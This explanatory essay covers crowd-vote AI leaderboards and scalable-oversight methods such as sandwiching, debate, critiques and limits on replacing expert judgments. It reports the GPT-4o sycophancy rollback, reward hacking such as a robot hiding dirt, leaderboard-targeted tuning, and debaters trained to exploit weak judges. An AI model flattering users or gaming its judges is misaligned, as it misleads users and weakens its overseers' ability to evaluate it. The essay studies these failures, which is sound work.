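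Bias also remains from features that nobody has measured. Arena's four original terms do not cover flattery, confident phrasing or invented detail. Training on user approval may produce these features even when developers don't intend it. A company that knew Arena subtracts points for bold text but not for warmth would also have a reason to make its models warmer.

These errors matter more when ratings are close. If the true effect of length were 0.15 and the calculation used 0.249, it would subtract 17 points too many from a model whose answers were consistently one standard deviation longer. That would hardly matter in a comparison between GPT-4 and an early open model, but on the text leaderboard of November 2026 it could move a model most of the way from first place to tenth.

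If the adjustment mainly removes bias, adjusted rankings should agree with benchmarks better than raw ones do. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both kinds with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured capability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side so readers can check how much a model's rank depends on presentation. Remeli and Hardt found that adding style terms made little difference when they ranked models with AI judges. Neither result rules out bias in the raw votes, but both are reasons not to treat a style-controlled rating as a measure of substance.

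An experiment could separate bias from merit in cases where regression can't. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting. Arena could show some voters an answer as the model wrote it and others the same answer without its headings and bold text, both against the same competing answer. Any difference in the votes would be due to the formatting. Length is harder to test because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content. Specialists would have to judge whether the missing part mattered.

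## What crowd rankings share with supervising systems more capable than people

People who train AI models face much the same difficulty as Arena's voters. They have to judge the work of a system that may know more than they do, and they often measure approval because they cannot measure quality directly. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to make such judgments reliable, and some methods researchers have tested might also help voters.

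The term "scalable oversight" first referred to a shortage of time. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models. For example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot cannot inspect every cupboard after every training run, so the owner might reward the robot for leaving no visible dirt. The robot would then earn the same reward by sweeping the dirt under a rug.

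Later researchers also worried about a shortage of ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Both shortages exist among Arena's voters.

To study how people can supervise a model more able than they are before AI systems surpassed people in general, Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did. Arena also has strong models and voters who may know less than the models do, but it usually has no experts to check the votes.

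### Where the comparison breaks down

A ranking can be correct despite judging errors that would ruin a training signal. Suppose judges approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If model A is right 80% of the time and model B 70%, judges will approve 78% of A's answers and 72% of B's, which is the correct order. Now suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding it for approval, and it starts writing wrong answers in a way that judges approve 95% of the time, perhaps by adding impressive citations. Those answers earn more reward on average than right ones, so training makes them more common.

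This difference shrinks when developers train models to do well on the leaderboard, as Meta did with its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Voters' errors can then affect how models behave, though through the developer's choices rather than directly through a reward.

Leaderboard organisers also have more time and a wider choice of judges. Arena can wait to see whether an agent's work succeeds, or hire specialists to re-judge a sample of battles. But experts are expensive, and the same ones are hard to hire twice. *EuroExec* (2026), which had people evaluate models on business decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models becomes harder over time because the organisers lose access to the original experts.

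Supervisors of the most capable models may be unable to rely on either experts or outcomes. On some tasks nobody knows enough to judge the answers, and training cannot wait years to find out whether advice was good. Even where experts exist, developers usually collect their judgments in advance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this delays training and that, as the model changes, the judgments may increasingly describe answers it no longer gives.

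### When user approval became a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the flattery worse.

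Adding a reward for user approval can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total.

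OpenAI also relied partly on users' approval when it checked the update before release. It tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, how much people use the model, and which of two answers they prefer side by side, so they partly resemble an Arena vote. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

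More users in the trial would probably not have changed the decision, because the users liked the model. They may also have judged each answer correctly. One reassuring reply may do no harm, but a model that agrees with everything does, and a pairwise vote on one conversation is poorly suited to finding that fault.

The episode is weaker evidence about the thumbs data alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of their effects. OpenAI still considers user feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The experts were also an imperfect safeguard, as none of them explicitly reported sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A leaderboard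 that gives each model one rating has the same limitation.

### Help from the model itself

The simplest aid is to let people question an AI model before they decide. Bowman and colleagues had participants answer multiple-choice questions with and without a chat assistant that often made mistakes. The questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question.

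| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The participants did better with the model than either did alone, but the experiment was small and in some ways easier than real supervision would be. Only four people counted towards each column, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who scored far above the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn how best to question the model. People supervising a system that knows more than anyone wouldn't get that feedback.

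The model's help made people more confident as well as more accurate. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they could not check them.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They offer a less encouraging explanation for some of the improvement, suggesting that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

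This strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose someone knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. They would score about 57% alone. If they accepted the model's answers instead of guessing, and 57% of those answers were right, they would score about 75%. Both scores are close to the actual MMLU results, yet the person never has to recognise a wrong answer. The benefit would disappear once the model could answer every question the person could.

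Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This helped when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but it brought no overall advantage. Extra doubt could only do harm on the 75% of questions that GPT-4 got right.

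In the second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and checked them online. Half also received research instructions from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The instructions gave no overall advantage. Jain and colleagues' raters had checked claims fairly accurately online, but they knew which sentence to check.

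### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping it would be easier to expose a lie than to defend one. In experiments up to 2024, debate tended to help when the debaters could quote a text the judge could not see, but short debates without full access to the evidence did not help. When the judge could see everything, debate was not consistently better than answering the question directly.

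In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. For each question, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

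| What people did between their two decisions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI adviser, who argued for an assigned side | 51% | 49% |
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Read a debate, with a majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The debate result is statistically significant, but random guessing would also have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%. More than half of the gain could therefore come from people doubting their false beliefs without adopting true ones. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would give the final 58% a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The people with a single adviser started at 51%, so they also had less room to improve just by doubting false beliefs.

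The voting results are stronger. They are consistent with 72 groups, and if the groups were independent, guessing would produce a result at least as far from half as 65% only about once in 100 experiments. This supports combining weak judgments, provided that something first makes the average judge right more than half the time. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

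Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Findings about AI judges may therefore not apply to human judges, or vice versa.

The experiment resembles a vote because people had to choose between a right and a wrong option. But the researchers had already reduced each question to one disputed claim, whereas two Arena answers might disagree on several facts, omit different things and vary in tone. Some debate experiments also restrict what judges can see. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed statements about COVID-19 without access to the scientific articles behind them, while Arena voters can look up sources.

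Training a model through debate again risks rewarding it for judges' errors. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

### A single written critique

A critique is shorter than a debate and may provide most of the same benefit. Elasky and colleagues had an AI model answer each problem and a second copy of the model critique the answer, either agreeing or disagreeing with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every answer automatically.

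The judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores low even if most of the answers are right. The table shows how many points the critic added compared with letting the answering model defend itself unopposed.

| Problems | Answering model and critic | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
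| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. With different instructions, the gain in the first row was only 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the two pairs where the critic made no difference, the judges checked far less once they had a critique to read.

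Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the judges were all AI models working on problems with definite solutions. Earlier studies that Elasky and colleagues cite found that AI critiques also help people spot flaws in summaries and code, but the AI critics sometimes invented flaws.

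### What happens as the gap grows

An aid that works today might fail when the supervised system is much stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly this happens. They had many AI models play both judge and debater, and compared each model's success in those roles with its general ability. Stronger models were usually better judges, but were no better at misleading judges when they debated.

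Engels and colleagues estimated from these trends that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the supervised system was 400 points above its supervisor, compared with 50% for a judge who chose at random. The estimate already allows for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next.

A success rate of 51.7% would be nearly useless for supervision, because a supervisor who had to accept or reject a single answer would be wrong 48% of the time. It might still be enough for a ranking, because a small advantage can add up over thousands of independent votes.

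The estimate depends on crowd votes, since Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general ability. A gap of 400 points means the stronger model would win about 91% of votes against the weaker one. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, and it has become harder to use for the top models. On the text ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 as a supervisor would look nearly as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are far apart on the Capabilities Index.

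### How many expert judgments votes can replace

Arena could pay experts to judge a small sample of battles and use the results to correct the votes, instead of helping every voter. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much expert labour such correction can save in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They mainly had AI judges in mind, but the mathematics applies to any cheap and possibly biased source of judgments.

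Suppose voters choose model X in 60% of 100,000 battles, and experts re-judge a random 1,000 of them. In that sample, voters chose X 61% of the time and experts 55%, so voters seem to overrate X by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from 60% gives a corrected figure of 54%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 6-point estimate, which depends on only 1,000 battles, so another million votes would hardly reduce it.

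The better votes predict experts' verdicts, the more expert labour they save. If the correlation between the two is ρ, votes can reduce the number of expert judgments needed by at most a fraction ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, for example, 750 expert judgments and unlimited votes are at best as informative as 1,000 expert judgments alone.

Dorner and colleagues then proved, under several assumptions, that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore replace at most half of the expert judgments.

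- Each answer gets one of two verdicts, such as right or wrong. For graded verdicts, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for the standard correction method.
- The experts judge a random sample.
- The correction has to be right on average whatever biases the judge has.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right.

An example shows where the limit comes from. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a judge also makes 100 mistakes when marking the answers. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so only half of its rejections are justified, and the saving is 44%. In the worst case, the judge approves everything, which saves nothing even though it agrees with the experts 90% of the time. High agreement therefore does not show that a judge is useful.

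The savings in expert judgments stayed below half in nearly all of Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, and were often much smaller. The clearest exception was when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model. Savings can also be greater when judging is much easier than doing the task, as judging a website may be easier than building one. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit on savings rises from half of the expert judgments to three-quarters.

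A weaker judge can also rank stronger models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might get 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and 30 wrong. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 of the other 30, while model B gets the same 70 right and 20 of the other 30. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees, so it gives A 90 marks, for the 70 shared right answers and the 20 questions that both get wrong. It gives B only 80, because B shares only 10 of its wrong answers.

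This is compatible with Remeli and Hardt's finding that weak judges often ranked stronger models well. The reversal requires a particular pattern of errors, and the judges in their study compared two answers instead of marking each one against an answer of their own. If a judge overrates every model by the same amount, the order stays correct. But if the bias can differ in any way from model to model, 80% agreement with experts guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores are more than 40 percentage points apart, and the best models on Arena are far closer than that.

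### Whether the limit applies to human voters

Dorner and colleagues say that their result also covers crowdworkers. Like the jury theorems, it applies to voters only where an independent standard of quality exists. But with pairwise votes, a model's "score" is the share of battles it deserves to win, which is close to 50% among the best models. Voters who agree with experts 65% of the time are more accurate than that, so the proof of the one-half limit does not cover them.

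The more general rule that the saving cannot exceed ρ² still applies. If two models are evenly matched, with no ties and with voters erring equally often in both directions, ρ = 2d − 1, where d is the detection rate. Measuring a win rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 expert judgments without votes. The next table shows how many it would take with unlimited votes.

| Detection rate | Largest saving | Expert judgments still needed |
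|---|---|---|
| 54% | less than 1% | 2,380 |
| 65% | 9% | 2,180 |
| 75% | 25% | 1,800 |
| 85% | 49% | 1,220 |
| 95% | 81% | 460 |

Voters would have to pick the better answer about 85% of the time to save half of the expert work. People managed 54% on exam problems beyond their knowledge, and at that accuracy millions of votes would save almost none of it. This conclusion holds unless we assume that voters' biases are similar for all the models or small compared with the gaps between them, which is hard to justify for models ranked next to each other at the top.

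### Aids in a public vote

Few of these methods have been used outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. A public website would have the added problem that its voters are unpaid and can leave at any time.

A full debate is probably too long for most voters. Six speeches of 100 words take two or three minutes to read, on top of the answers. People who stayed to vote would be more patient than those who left, and might want different things from a chatbot. Chatting with an assistant would take even longer, since Bowman and colleagues' participants averaged about 11 turns on each MMLU question. If voters simply accepted the assistant's advice, the ranking could also end up reflecting the assistant's opinions instead of theirs.

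Weighting votes by confidence would be easier, because voters would only have to move a slider. Carro and colleagues found that people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, although few people were that confident. But on Arena, a confident vote may reflect a strong taste for one style. Anyone trying to manipulate the ranking would also claim to be certain every time.

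A short critique of each answer seems the most practical aid. It could flag a citation that does not support its claim or a restaurant that does not exist, and the voter could check the flagged error. It would help only with prompts where the answers differ in substance. In the earlier example, 10% of prompts separated the two models and the better one led by 6 points. Raising the detection rate from 65% to 80% would increase that lead to about 13 points.

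The critic could introduce a bias just as large. Suppose two models are equally good, and 10% of each model's answers contain a serious mistake that voters would miss without the critic. The critic comes from the same company as one of the models. It detects only 40% of the related model's mistakes, because it tends to make the same ones, but 60% of the other model's. If voters reject an answer whenever the critic objects to that answer and not the other, the related model will win about 51% of the votes and gain 7 points.

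Arena could reduce the problem by rotating critics from different companies and hiding which one wrote each critique. That would not help with mistakes that all the critics make, and the leading models may well share many. Voters would also need a way to dismiss invented objections. Otherwise, a critic that objected to everything could make careful answers look doubtful.

Arena could measure both effects before changing its rankings. It could show voters answers that specialists have already judged, and give half of the voters critiques as well. If the critiques helped, the voters who saw them would agree with the specialists more often than the others did. Arena would also have to compare the results for each pairing of critic and model, because an improvement in average accuracy could hide an advantage for models from the critic's own family.
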